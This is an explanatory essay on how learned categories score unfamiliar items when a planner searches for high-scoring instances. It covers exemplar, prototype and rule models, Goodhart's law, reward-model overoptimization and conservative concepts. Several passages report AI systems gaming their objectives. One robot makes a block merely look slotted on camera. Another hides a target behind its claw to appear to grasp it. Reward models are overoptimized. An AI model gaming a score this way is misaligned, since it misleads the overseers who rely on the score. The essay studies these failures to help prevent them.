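# Which learned categories keep their meaning when a planner searches for high-scoring instances

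## What happens when a learned category becomes a target

A category is a set of things that people treat alike for some purpose, such as edible mushrooms, polite replies or bridges that will hold. People and machine-learning systems learn most of their categories from examples. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a learner keeps the examples themselves, a summary of them, or a rule that sorts them. The disagreement has lasted partly because all three accounts usually predict the same judgments, such as that a robin is a bird. Their predictions differ for odd or extreme cases.

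How much extreme cases matter depends on how the category is used. A system that sorts the cases it is given will encounter few extreme ones, but a system that tries to find or make the highest-scoring case will encounter them routinely, because the highest-scoring ones tend to be extreme.

The *intended category* is the set of things that the person who set the task would accept on reflection. The *learned category* is the membership score that the system has learned, which may differ from the intended category for cases that nobody has checked.

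### The burrito problem

*Conservative concept boundary*, an AI safety page on the wiki Arbital, gives a standard example. Someone shows an agent five burritos and five things that are not burritos, then asks it to make a new burrito that a person can safely eat. The new one cannot match any of the original five burritos molecule for molecule, so the agent has to generalize.

None of the five non-burritos contained botulinum toxin. The ten examples therefore fit "burrito, poisoned or not" as well as they fit the intended category, which excludes poisoned burritos, and an agent that settles on the simplest category that fits has no reason to exclude them. The person could add a botulinum burrito to the rejects, but the learned category may still admit a burrito containing ricin, and adding that one may not rule out a burrito containing radioactive iodine.

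### Sorting what arrives and searching for what scores well

A classifier labels the items it is given. If cooks hand it plates, for example, its accuracy is the share it labels correctly among the plates that cooks tend to hand over. A *planner*, meaning any process that generates or selects options by their score, supplies the items itself.

Suppose a burrito recognizer errs on one object in ten thousand, and a planner uses it to score a million candidates and keeps the top one. About a hundred candidates will have wrong scores. If even one of those errors lifts a non-burrito above every real burrito, the planner keeps a non-burrito, although the recognizer is as accurate as before. Conversely, a recognizer can rank a thousand soups in the wrong order and still be a good target, as long as it scores them all far below any burrito.

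Something close to this has happened with a robot. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a case heard from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Researchers trained a robot to recognize a block sitting in a slot, then to produce a scene it would recognize as showing this. The robot put the block where it looked slotted on camera, though the block was far from the slot. Adding data on the robot's joint positions apparently fixed the problem.

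Language models provide better measurements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. A training algorithm then shifts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is the *proxy score*, which the search optimizes. A *gold score* is a better measure of what people wanted, but it is harder to obtain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, describes the difficulty as a mismatch between two distributions of answers. The reward model learns from one, the optimized language model produces the other, and good prediction on the first does not guarantee good behavior on the second.

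A reward model's accuracy on test comparisons partly predicts how well a search using its scores will turn out. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same base, flipped a different share of the training labels for each, and used each model in turn as the gold score for the others. They ran two kinds of search. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the language model itself, and they ran it with no penalty for drifting from the starting point. PPO applied more *optimization pressure*, which is how far a search moves the choice away from what would ordinarily have come out. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the gain in gold score under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, but reward models of similar accuracy still led to quite different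 results. The most predictive test items were comparisons between middling and poor answers for best-of-n, and between top and middling answers for PPO.

The relation looks weaker when the reward models differ in more than the amount of label noise. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 reward models chosen for their wide range of benchmark scores. The correlation between accuracy and gold-score gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, reports an intermediate result. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor training results, but all the decent-to-good reward models, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced about equally good language models. Wen and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both used another reward model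 as the gold score, which is a weakness because their correlations measure how well one learned score stands in for another. That may be easier or harder than standing in for human judgment.

A search does not find every flaw in a score, either. An agent that starts from ordinary cooking and adjusts its recipe a little may never come near the toxin. Shang and colleagues prove for a simplified kind of language model that an output with a mistaken score below the current average generally attracts no probability during training. Mistakes about outputs that the starting model almost never produces also do little harm, but the bound behind this second result requires those outputs to be exponentially rarer the longer training runs.

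Engineers who search for new designs using only a fixed dataset of past measurements have the same trouble. They fit a model to the data and look for the design it rates highest. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between the designs in the dataset and the near-optimal designs as the dominant source of error. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes that a naively trained model can overestimate designs outside its data.

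### What the learner keeps, and how a new item can be unusual

An *exemplar model* stores individual examples and scores a new item by its similarity to them. It would compare a new burrito with each of the five examples. A *prototype model* stores one summary point per category, such as a burrito of average length, weight and filling, and scores a new item by its similarity to that point. The summary point may not match any of the five examples. A *rule model* classifies items by a stated condition or boundary, such as "a tortilla rolled around a filling".

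People seem to differ in which of these they rely on. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, describe an experiment by McDaniel and colleagues in which participants learned to predict one number from another. The relationship was V-shaped, and training covered only the region near the bottom of the V. Everyone did well on new inputs inside that region, so the difference between participants appeared only outside it. There, some continued the arms of the V upward, while others predicted nothing higher than the values they had already seen.

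"Outside the training range" covers more than one situation, though, and a burrito can be unusual in ways that call for different remedies.

An instance can be atypical while staying within the range of the examples. A burrito could be as long as the longest of the five examples and as light as the lightest. No example had that combination, but each measurement appears among them, and there are known burritos on either side of the new one.

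A high-scoring instance can be extreme on a dimension that matters. If some of the rejected burritos were stale and the accepted ones were fresh, the examples show that fresher is better within the range they cover. They don't show whether a burrito can be too fresh, or what "fresher" would mean past a certain point.

It can also differ on a dimension that never varied in training, as the poisoned burrito does, and then the training examples do not even establish a direction along that dimension. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an ordinary example from a video-game experiment. An agent earned reward only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct in every training case, but because the coin had never been anywhere but the end, "collect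 the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward.

### Maximizing, and getting by as cheaply as possible

Which of these unusual items an agent reaches depends on how it searches. One kind of planner maximizes the category score, making the most burrito-like thing it can. According to Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, the maximum of a function tends to lie at an extreme edge of the available options, where the result may be a very unnatural instance of the category or not an instance at all. With the stale and fresh examples, the maximizer removes every trace of staleness and then keeps going in the same direction.

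A participant in the Arbital discussion suggested the gentler aim of making the thing *most likely* to be a burrito instead of the *most burrito-like* thing. That would help if the agent took seriously the hypothesis that a burrito can be too fresh. The reply was that an agent maximizing a probability is still maximizing a score, and might produce a strange object whose appearance makes human judges certain that it is a burrito.

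The other kind of planner looks for the option that uses the fewest resources while still passing a threshold, such as something that barely counts as a burrito. In Arbital's example, an agent ordered to paint every car pink could use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper, and poisonous paint may be cheaper still. This kind of planner tests exactly where the category's boundary lies, while a maximizer tests how the score behaves far beyond the best examples. A learned category could be accurate in one of these regions and wrong in the other.

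Both planners tend to remove whatever the score leaves out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth works through a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which several good features compete for limited resources and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximizing the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible value. In Neth's small example, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. The true value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. The proxy is highest when x is about 4.25 and y is zero, which gives a true value of about 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), where the total is 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4, so neglecting a feature does not always leave people worse off than before. For the burrito, let x be flavor and y be kitchen hygiene.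 If all ten examples came from clean kitchens, hygiene never varied, so the learned category probably ignores it, and a planner could save money on soap without lowering the score.

### Noise, and relations that change

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) set them out more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In the *causal* variant, someone raises the measure in a way that bypasses the goal, as the robot did with its block. In the *adversarial* variant, another agent exploits the measure for its own aims. The other two variants, *regressional* and *extremal*, require only selection by score.

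Regressional Goodhart arises when a proxy is the goal plus noise, because selecting for a high proxy selects for both. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 3 and 1, a candidate that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected goal value of 3, and one that scores 8 has an expected goal value of 6. On average, noise accounts for the other quarter of the score, but the highest scorer is still the best choice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same ratio for all candidates above a high threshold. They class this case as benign because the expected goal value keeps rising with the threshold, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates shrinks toward zero.

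Picking the highest-scoring option stops being the best choice when some scores are much noisier than others. In an example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Five more are worth −$20 each, and the estimates of those have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, but an agent that takes the highest one will choose a bad action about nine times in ten.

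Extremal Goodhart is a change in the relation between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. In *model insufficiency*, the learner has fitted a model that is too simple, though the simplification was harmless within the range of the data. Suppose the true appeal of a burrito with s grams of added salt is 10s − s², and all the examples had between zero and one gram. The straight line 9s fits them to within a quarter of a point, but at twelve grams it gives 108 when the true appeal is −24. In a *change of regime*, the learner may have learned the relation exactly, but a different process takes over outside that range. Their example is wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Similarly, a tortilla holds each extra spoonful of filling until it splits.

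Of the Goodhart variants, extremal Goodhart depends most on how a system represents a category. Regressional Goodhart affects any inexact score, whether it comes from stored examples, a prototype or a rule, and the usual remedy is a more precise score (unless the noise is heavy-tailed, with enormous errors common enough to outweigh the goal). Extremal Goodhart depends on how the score extends beyond the examples, which differs among the three representations. There is some evidence that noise alone doesn't fully explain overoptimization in practice. Wen and colleagues worked out how accuracy should relate to overoptimization if regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise were the only cause, and found that reward models of similar accuracy behaved quite differently.

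There are four competing proposals for dealing with this. The first is to draw the category narrowly around the known examples, so that an ingredient counts against a candidate burrito if no accepted burrito has contained it. The second is to give the agent a prototype or an ideal to aim for, so that overshooting it lowers the score. The third is to state the rule, "safe for a person to eat", on the grounds that a stated rule can cover cases that no example does. The fourth is to limit the search, however the category is represented, by having the agent settle for a good enough burrito or ask before making a strange one.

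## How the three models score items unlike their training examples

All four proposals depend on how a learned category scores items not seen in training. Each of the three representations has a formula for these scores, and one small example shows where the formulas differ.

Suppose a person accepts burritos 6, 7 and 8 inches long (category A) and rejects rolls 2, 3 and 4 inches long (category B). Let x be the length of a new item, and assume for now that items differ only in length. The important lengths are 7, the middle of the accepted examples, 8, the longest accepted length, and 20, far longer than any training example.

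### Stored examples

The best-known exemplar model is the *generalized context model*, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. It starts from the distance between a new item x and a stored example e:

d(x, e) = (Σ wₘ · |xₘ − eₘ|^r)^(1/r)

The sum runs over the dimensions m on which items can differ. The *attention weight* wₘ sets how much a difference on dimension m counts. When r = 1, the formula adds the weighted differences to give "city-block" distance, which researchers use for dimensions that people can easily attend to one at a time, such as size and angle. Setting r = 2 gives straight-line distance, which suits dimensions that people tend to perceive as a blend.

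Distance then becomes similarity:

s(x, e) = exp(−c · d(x, e)^p)

Similarity is 1 for an exact match and falls toward zero as distance grows. The *sensitivity* c sets how fast it falls. With p = 1 the fall is exponential, so each extra inch multiplies similarity by the same fraction. With p = 2 similarity follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, which drops much more steeply at long distances.

Next, the model adds up the new item's similarity to every stored example of a category. This sum is the *absolute score*:

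S_A(x) = Σ s(x, e), over all examples e in A

To predict a choice between the two categories, the model compares their sums. The result is the *relative score*:

P(A | x) = S_A(x)^γ / (S_A(x)^γ + S_B(x)^γ)

The exponent γ controls how strongly the learner favors the category with the larger sum. If the sums for A and B are in a ratio of 3 to 1, a learner with γ = 1 picks A 75% of the time, and a learner with γ = 2 picks it 90% of the time.

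Suppose c = 1, similarity is exponential, γ = 1 and the attention weight on length is 1. A new 7-inch burrito matches one stored burrito exactly and differs by an inch from two others, so S_A = 1 + 2e^−1, or about 1.74. The rejected rolls are three, four and five inches away, and their similarities add up to 0.075, so the relative score is about 0.96. At 8 inches the absolute score falls to 1.50 because the new burrito is at the edge of its group, but the relative score rises to 0.98 because the burrito is also farther from the rejected rolls.

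At 20 inches the absolute score is about 0.000009, but the relative score is still 0.98. Because each rejected roll in this example is exactly four inches shorter than one of the accepted burritos, S_B is e^−4 times S_A, or about 1.8% of it, for any x beyond 8. As x grows, both sums approach zero but their ratio stays the same, so a 200-inch burrito would also get a relative score of 0.98.

Changing the settings doesn't help much. Raising γ to 2 lifts the plateau to 0.9997 but doesn't make it slope down. Gaussian similarity with c = 1 is worse. At 20 inches, similarity is e^−144 to the nearest accepted burrito and e^−256 to the nearest rejected roll, so the relative score equals 1 to more than forty decimal places.

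The relative score makes sense when every item must belong to A or B. Shi, Griffiths and Feldman (2010), in *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference*, show that the exemplar formula approximates a Bayesian calculation if the stored examples are a random sample of past cases and similarity is proportional to the probability of observing the new item given the stored one. The relative score then approximates the probability that an item belongs to A, given that it belongs to A or B. That is the right thing to calculate if cooks only ever hand over burritos and small rolls, but a planner can make things that are neither.

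Shi and colleagues also point out that the approximation becomes unstable when few stored examples lie near the item, because those few carry nearly all the weight. At 20 inches, the 8-inch burrito accounts for two-thirds of S_A. Adding a single example longer than 8 inches could overturn the result, as a later case will show.

The absolute score does fall at 20 inches, but it ignores the rejected examples. Suppose a planner wants the shortest burrito with an absolute score of at least 0.5. It makes one 4.9 inches long, although an item of that length is more similar to the rejects (0.61) than to the accepted burritos (0.50). The relative score would have ruled this item out, at 0.45. So the absolute score can be the worse choice when a planner does as little as possible to meet a threshold, although the relative score can be worse when the planner seeks extreme items.

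Sensitivity, c, also affects scores, mostly for items between the examples. At c = 1, a 7.5-inch burrito, halfway between two accepted ones, has an absolute score of 1.44. At c = 5, its score is 0.16, while the three stored lengths each score about 1. Raising sensitivity therefore turns one broad hump centered on 7, which is hard to distinguish from a prototype, into three separate spikes.

### One average per category

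A prototype model can use the same equations but store only one point per category. The natural choice here is the category's average, which is 7 inches for A and 3 inches for B. With exponential similarity and c = 1, the absolute score for A is 1 at 7 inches, 0.37 at 8 and about 0.000002 at 20.

The relative score is 0.98 at every length from 7 inches up. This plateau is exactly the same as the exemplar model's because the averages are also four inches apart. Beyond 8 inches, nobody could tell from the relative score whether the learner had kept six examples or two averages. Within the range of the training examples, the two models' scores can differ a good deal. If the person had accepted only a 6-inch and an 8-inch burrito, the prototype would still be 7 inches, and a 7-inch burrito would get the top absolute score of 1. An exemplar model with c = 5 would give it 0.013.

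Gaussian similarity produces a more surprising result. The relative score depends only on the ratio of the two similarities, and the logarithm of that ratio, the *log-odds*, is

ln(S_A / S_B) = c(x − 3)² − c(x − 7)² = 8c(x − 5)

The x² terms cancel, leaving a straight line that crosses zero at 5 inches and rises without limit. With a low sensitivity of c = 0.1, the relative score is 0.83 at 7 inches, 0.92 at 8 and 0.999994 at 20. The burrito that best matches the prototype therefore doesn't get the highest score. A learner that has stored only two averages behaves as if it were applying the rule "longer than 5 inches", with more confidence the longer the burrito is.

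The same cancellation happens with any number of dimensions if both prototypes share the same weights and sensitivity. The log-odds is then a weighted sum of the item's features minus a constant, as in a linear rule. But if A has a sensitivity of 1 and B only 0.5, similarity to B fades more slowly with distance and exceeds similarity to A beyond about 16.7 inches. The model then rejects the 20-inch burrito, though only because it counts as an extremely long example of a *short roll*. This would hold a planner back, but for a reason that has little to do with what the person wanted.

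### Boundaries

A linear rule assigns an item to A when

f(x) = Σ vₘ · xₘ − b

is above zero. Each vₘ is a fixed number that says how much dimension m counts and in which direction, and b sets the boundary. In the example f(x) = x − 5, which comes to 2 at 7 inches, 3 at 8 and 15 at 20.

Whether the rule leads a planner to choose a longer burrito depends on how the planner uses f. If it maximizes f, it will make the longest burrito that the kitchen allows. If it uses only the sign of f, then 7, 8 and 20 inches are equally good, and cost or habit will determine the length. Many models fall between these two cases and pass f through an S-shaped curve, such as 1/(1 + e^−f), which gives 0.88 at 7 inches, 0.95 at 8 and 0.9999997 at 20. A planner that maximizes this output will still choose the longest burrito, even though the differences at the top are tiny.

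Kruschke (2009), in *Models of Attentional Learning*, contrasts rules with stored examples by how broad their conditions are. A rule's condition might be "anything taller than 3 cm", while a stored example's condition is closer to "very nearly 3 cm tall, 2 cm wide, green and over a kilogram". The rule's breadth makes it useful for new cases, but it also means the rule covers many cases nobody has tested.

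But a rule can also have an upper limit. *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces* (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1998) allows rules with either one or two boundaries. "Between 5 and 9 inches" and "longer than 5 inches" both classify all six examples correctly, so the training data don't favor either rule. If a planner scores each item by its distance inside the nearer boundary, the two-sided rule gives 2 at 7 inches, 1 at 8 and −11 at 20. A learner that prefers the simpler rule will choose "longer than 5 inches", which has no upper limit.

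Nosofsky and Palmeri start with boundaries perpendicular to one axis, so each rule concerns a single dimension. LaShell (2010), in *What's in a Rule*, argues that people can also use diagonal boundaries, which combine two dimensions, such as a limit on the ratio of height to width. Diagonal boundaries would give a planner more directions to search, but they extend without limit, just as perpendicular ones do.

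### Rules with exceptions

Real categories rarely follow a simple rule completely. Suppose the person now rejects a roll 12 inches long, so that "longer than 5 inches" has one exception. The generalized context model stores this roll as another example of B, and it becomes the nearest example to every longer roll. The relative score for A at 20 inches drops from 0.98 to 0.03. Two other models combine rules with stored items, and they can still favor A at 20 inches.

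RULEX, short for "rule-plus-exception", treats learning as a search for a rule that works. *Analyzing the RULEX model of category learning* (Navarro, 2005) describes the steps for items with two-valued features. The learner first tries rules on one dimension and drops each at its first mistake. If they all fail, the learner either looks for a one-dimensional rule that is right often enough or tries rules that combine two dimensions, and switches to the other search if the first one fails. Once a rule passes, the learner starts memorizing exceptions and becomes less likely to store each new one as the list grows. For continuous dimensions like length, Nosofsky and Palmeri add a similarity test. The learner consults the exceptions with probability Σs / (Σs + v), where Σs is the item's summed similarity to them and v is a constant, and otherwise applies the rule. With v = 0.2 and the other settings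 as before, the learner consults the 12-inch exception 83% of the time at 12 inches and 0.2% of the time at 20. So RULEX rejects most 12-inch rolls and accepts nearly every 20-inch one.

ATRIUM, a neural-network model by Michael Erickson and John Kruschke, has a rule module, an exemplar module, and a gate that divides control between them. *Learning of rules that have high-frequency exceptions* (Kruschke and Erickson, 1994) introduced its forerunner, in which each rule unit responds to everything on one side of a boundary and each exemplar unit responds only to a limited region around its stored item. The gate takes its input from the exemplar units alone, so a familiar exception can override the rule. *Learning of Categories Composed of Rules and Exceptions* (Erickson and Kruschke, 1996) describes an updated version in which the gate also controls how much each module learns. Far from every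 stored item, the exemplar units stop responding, and the gate's bias alone determines each module's share of control. As a simplified example, let the exemplar module's share be 1/(1 + e^−(6s − 3)), where s is similarity to the 12-inch roll. The combined score for A is then 0.07 at 12 inches and 0.95 at 20. If the bias is +3 instead of −3, so that the exemplar module has control by default, the score at 20 inches is also 0.07.

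The right answer depends on why the person rejected the 12-inch roll. If it was too long, then a 20-inch one is worse, and the exemplar model is right. If the cook had dropped it on the floor, its length was incidental, and the rule should still apply to longer rolls. None of the models has information about the reason. Psychologists have used arrangements like this one to find out which model people resemble. Some of LaShell's participants followed the rule at the extremes, and others followed the exception.

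RULEX also shows that training can do little to correct a rule's errors outside the training range. Navarro calculates how long a rule lasts in the first stage of the search. If a rule is right about k of the n training items, and the items come up at random with replacement, the chance that it makes its first mistake on trial t is (k/n)^(t−1) × (n − k)/n. A rule that is wrong about one item in a hundred lasts a hundred trials on average. In the original six-item example, "longer than 5 inches" is right about all six, so k equals n and the chance of a mistake is always zero. More practice on those six items would never give the learner a reason to drop the rule, even if it misclassifies 20-inch burritos.

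### Leaving room for "neither"

The constant v in RULEX suggests a repair for the relative score. When an item resembles none of the exceptions, v dominates the denominator and the probability of consulting them falls to zero. A constant can do the same for categories. Take γ = 1 and add a small number k:

S_A / (S_A + S_B + k)

The constant acts like a third category, "neither", to which every item is equally similar. The other terms shrink as items get further from the examples, so the constant hardly matters at first but eventually becomes the largest term.

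With k = 0.1, the score is 0.91 at 7 inches, 0.92 at 8 and 0.00009 at 20. The plateau is gone, and the score peaks at exactly 8 inches. Shorter burritos are closer to the rejects, and longer ones are farther from every example while k stays fixed. This score favors items unlike the rejects, as the relative score does, and falls with distance from the data, as the absolute score does. The 4.9-inch roll scores 0.41, so a planner looking for the shortest burrito that scores 0.5 has to make it about 5.1 inches long.

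The smaller k is, the longer a burrito can be before its score drops below one half. With k = 0.1, that happens at about 10.7 inches, and each tenfold cut in k adds another 2.3 inches. With k at one millionth, the limit is beyond 22 inches, so the 20-inch burrito passes. When k is above about 0.28, similarity to the rejects counts for so little next to k that the peak score moves back to 7 inches.

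The six examples don't determine k, because none of them was "neither". Nosofsky and Palmeri estimated v from people's answers to new items, and the best-fitting values were 0.31, 0.17 and 0.17 in three sets of data. But those values describe when people fall back on a rule, so they are at most a hint about when an item belongs to no category. Setting k requires either choosing a value or collecting examples of things that are neither burritos nor small rolls.

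*Perceptual Categorization*, by Jones, Wills and McLaren, considers several ways to turn a pair of sums into a score, as models of how a network's output becomes a response. They include a ratio, a difference, exponential versions of both and a winner-take-all contest. The choice greatly affects the score at 20 inches. The exponential ratio, e^S_A / (e^S_A + e^S_B), depends on the difference between the sums instead of their ratio. It gives 0.84 at 7 inches and 0.81 at 8 inches. At 20 inches both sums are nearly zero, so their difference is too, and the score is 0.50. In a winner-take-all contest, the larger sum wins however small both are, so A wins at all three lengths.

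### A dimension that never varied

The poisoned burrito is a harder case than the long one. Representing it requires a second dimension, t, for milligrams of toxin, and all six training items have t = 0.

With city-block distance, the distance from a new item to any stored example is its difference in length plus w·t, where w is the attention weight on toxin. With exponential similarity, a sum in the exponent becomes a product, so

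s = exp(−c · |x − e|) × exp(−c · w · t)

The second factor is the same for every stored example, accepted or rejected, because none of them contained toxin. It therefore multiplies both S_A and S_B and cancels from the relative score. A 7-inch burrito scores 0.96 whether it contains no toxin, 10 milligrams or a kilogram, and changing the attention weight doesn't make the score depend on toxin.

The cancellation depends on the formula. It also happens with straight-line distance and Gaussian similarity, because the exponent still splits into a sum. It fails with straight-line distance and *exponential* similarity. With length and toxin both weighted 1, 10 milligrams of toxin lowers the relative score of a 7-inch burrito from 0.96 to 0.67. As t grows, all six examples become almost equally far away, and the score drifts toward one half. This gives only limited protection, because a lethal object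 still scores as about equally likely to be a burrito or not.

The absolute score keeps the toxin factor if w is above zero. With w = 0.5, 10 milligrams of toxin multiplies it by e^−5, cutting it from 1.74 to 0.012. The score with the constant k = 0.1 also falls, from 0.91 to 0.10, because the constant doesn't shrink along with the sums. If w is zero, the toxin changes neither score.

The training items don't determine what w should be. In ALCOVE, Kruschke's neural-network version of the generalized context model, attention weights change during training to reduce errors. If color varied among the examples but had nothing to do with the right answer, attending to it would cause mistakes and its weight would fall. People seem to do something similar. Kruschke reports that they learn a category much faster when they can ignore one of its two dimensions than when they need both. But the training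 items all have the same value on the toxin dimension, so changing w doesn't affect the distances between them or the errors, and w stays at its starting value. In versions of the model where all the dimensions share a fixed total of attention, putting weight on toxin leaves less for length, so a learner trying to reduce errors will shift weight from toxin to length.

The toxin weight therefore has to come from outside the examples. ALCOVE, as LaShell describes it, has a *salience* setting that makes one dimension count for more than another and does not change with learning. Someone who knows about poison could set it high for the toxin dimension.

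The weight w on toxin would have to be very high, because a fatal dose of botulinum toxin is a fraction of a milligram. With w = 0.5, a tenth of a milligram lowers the absolute score of a 7-inch burrito by about 5%, to 1.65, still above the 1.50 of the 8-inch burrito that the person accepted. Similarity depends on the units and weights in the distance formula, which need not be related to harm.

A rule learned from the same examples does no better. The RULEX search would try a rule such as "no toxin means A" and drop it at the first rejected roll, because that roll has no toxin either. It would keep "longer than 5 inches", which doesn't mention toxin. A person could state a rule about toxin directly, but that rule would not have come from the examples.

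The table lists the scores for the original six examples, with c = 1 and w = 0.5 unless otherwise noted. The last column shows the length that a maximizing planner would choose for a toxin-free burrito.

| Score for category A | 7 in. | 8 in. | 20 in. | 7 in. with 10 mg toxin | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples, absolute | 1.74 | 1.50 | 0.000009 | 0.012 | 7 |
| Stored examples, relative | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | any from 8 up |
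| Stored examples, relative with k = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.00009 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Stored examples, exponential ratio | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Prototypes, absolute | 1 | 0.37 | 0.000002 | 0.007 | 7 |
| Prototypes, relative | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | any from 7 up |
| Gaussian prototypes, relative, c = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.999994 | 0.83 | longest possible |
| Rule, distance above 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 2 | longest possible |

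The first four rows use the same six stored lengths, but they lead a planner to different lengths, and in one row the search has no stopping point. By contrast, stored examples and prototypes have the same relative score for every length beyond 8. When a planner can search outside the range of its examples, how a system calculates its score matters at least as much as what it has stored.

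## The case for staying close to known examples

In the last example, toxin lowered a burrito's absolute score only because the toxin dimension had some attention weight. A defender of stored examples can therefore propose giving every dimension some weight and accepting a new item only if it resembles the approved ones in every respect.

The approved examples can exclude dangers that nobody considered. The five accepted burritos contained no botulinum toxin, ricin, broken glass or poison that chemists have yet to invent. If the agent treats an ingredient's absence from the accepted burritos as a reason to leave it out, those five examples exclude all of these dangers at once, whereas someone who writes a rule or collects rejects has to think of each one separately. Staying close to the examples also has little downside for ordinary tasks, since people who ask for a burrito mostly want one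 like those they have eaten before.

### A boundary that is both simple and narrow

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this idea on Arbital under the name *conservative concept*. He starts with numbers. A learner asks about seven of them, and a person says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no to 4, 14 and 28. At least four categories fit these answers:

- "All odd numbers" is simple, but it admits −1 and 9^999.
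- "All odd numbers from 3 to 19" is still simple and admits nine numbers.
- "All primes from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and admits seven.
- "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits four, but it is just a list.

A learner that selects only for simplicity picks "all odd numbers". A conservative learner looks for a category that is simple and also admits as few items as possible, so it favors one of the two categories that stop at 19. It must still weigh simplicity, because an agent that learned "burrito" as a list of its five known examples could never make a sixth.

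The answers don't determine how much simplicity the learner should give up for a narrower boundary. The four accepted numbers would be evidence for a narrow category if the person had drawn them at random from the intended one. The chance of drawing those four in order, with replacement, is 1 in 9^4 (6,561) for the odd numbers from 3 to 19 and 1 in 7^4 (2,401) for the primes in that range, which favors the primes by 2.7 to 1. But in Yudkowsky's example the learner chooses the numbers, so all four categories predict the seven answers equally well. The reason to choose a narrow boundary here is that letting in a bad burrito may kill somebody, which is worse than missing a good one.

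Commenters on the Arbital page compared the proposal to an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives, perhaps a hundred times the penalty for false negatives. Yudkowsky resisted the comparison because the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. A penalty applies only to mistakes on the labeled examples, and the category "burrito, poisoned or not" makes no mistakes on the original ten, so increasing the penalty would not rule it out.

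### Causes, plans and unusual steps

Two burritos can produce the same camera image although only one is poisonous. Yudkowsky therefore wants the agent to model what caused its observations and draw the boundary around those causes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case in which this would have mattered. People compared pairs of video clips of a robot and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The clips showed only one viewpoint, and the robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. A narrow boundary around images of grasping might well have admitted that image, but a boundary around the positions of the claw and the object would have excluded it.

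*Conservative planning* applies the idea to the method as well as the result. An agent making a burrito would rather buy ingredients and cook them than build nanomachines to assemble it, because people normally make burritos by cooking. In a video game, an agent that has watched players run around would carry a box across the room on foot even if it could fly. This preference can also back up other safeguards. If a loophole in a limit on side effects allowed an agent to take stars apart to make pink paint, the preference would still count against doing so, because it is an unusual step.

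Sometimes an unusual plan is better in other ways, such as having fewer side effects. The agent can then flag the unusual step for a person to review before it acts. With this review, the policy rules out fewer good plans, but only if the person can judge the step.

Yudkowsky does not present conservatism as a full solution. Without it, an agent that had learned from smiling faces might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces. A conservative agent might insist on real people who feel pleasure, but still give them heroin, because the drug already exists and its use has plenty of precedent.

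*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves that an idealized agent can avoid causing unprecedented events without anyone listing the dangers or defining "bad". The agent is pessimistic about the results of its actions. With enough pessimism, it avoids causing any unprecedented event within a chosen class of complexity, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers like. It still performs at least as well as the mentor it learns from. The paper shows that this policy is coherent, but it gives no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind and so leaves open whether anyone can build one.

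### What counts as close

Every new burrito differs from the old ones, if only in place and time. The agent therefore needs a similarity metric that counts some differences and discounts others, and a planner can exploit the discounted ones, as the toxin calculation showed.

Being strict about many dimensions quickly excludes good items. Suppose the agent accepts a burrito only if each of its measurements lies within the range of the approved examples. If five burritos are approved and a sixth good one comes from the same kitchen, it is equally likely to take any of the six places in a ranking by weight, so it has a 2/6 chance of being the lightest or heaviest and falling outside the range. With ten independent dimensions, the chance that it stays in range on all of them is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. With a hundred approved examples, that chance rises to 82%, but it drops to about 14% if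 there are also a hundred dimensions.

So a strict boundary needs either many examples or someone to decide which dimensions matter. That decision is much of what the exemplar position was supposed to make unnecessary. Choosing dimensions is still easier than listing dangers, because a rule like "count every ingredient" covers poisons the person has never heard of.

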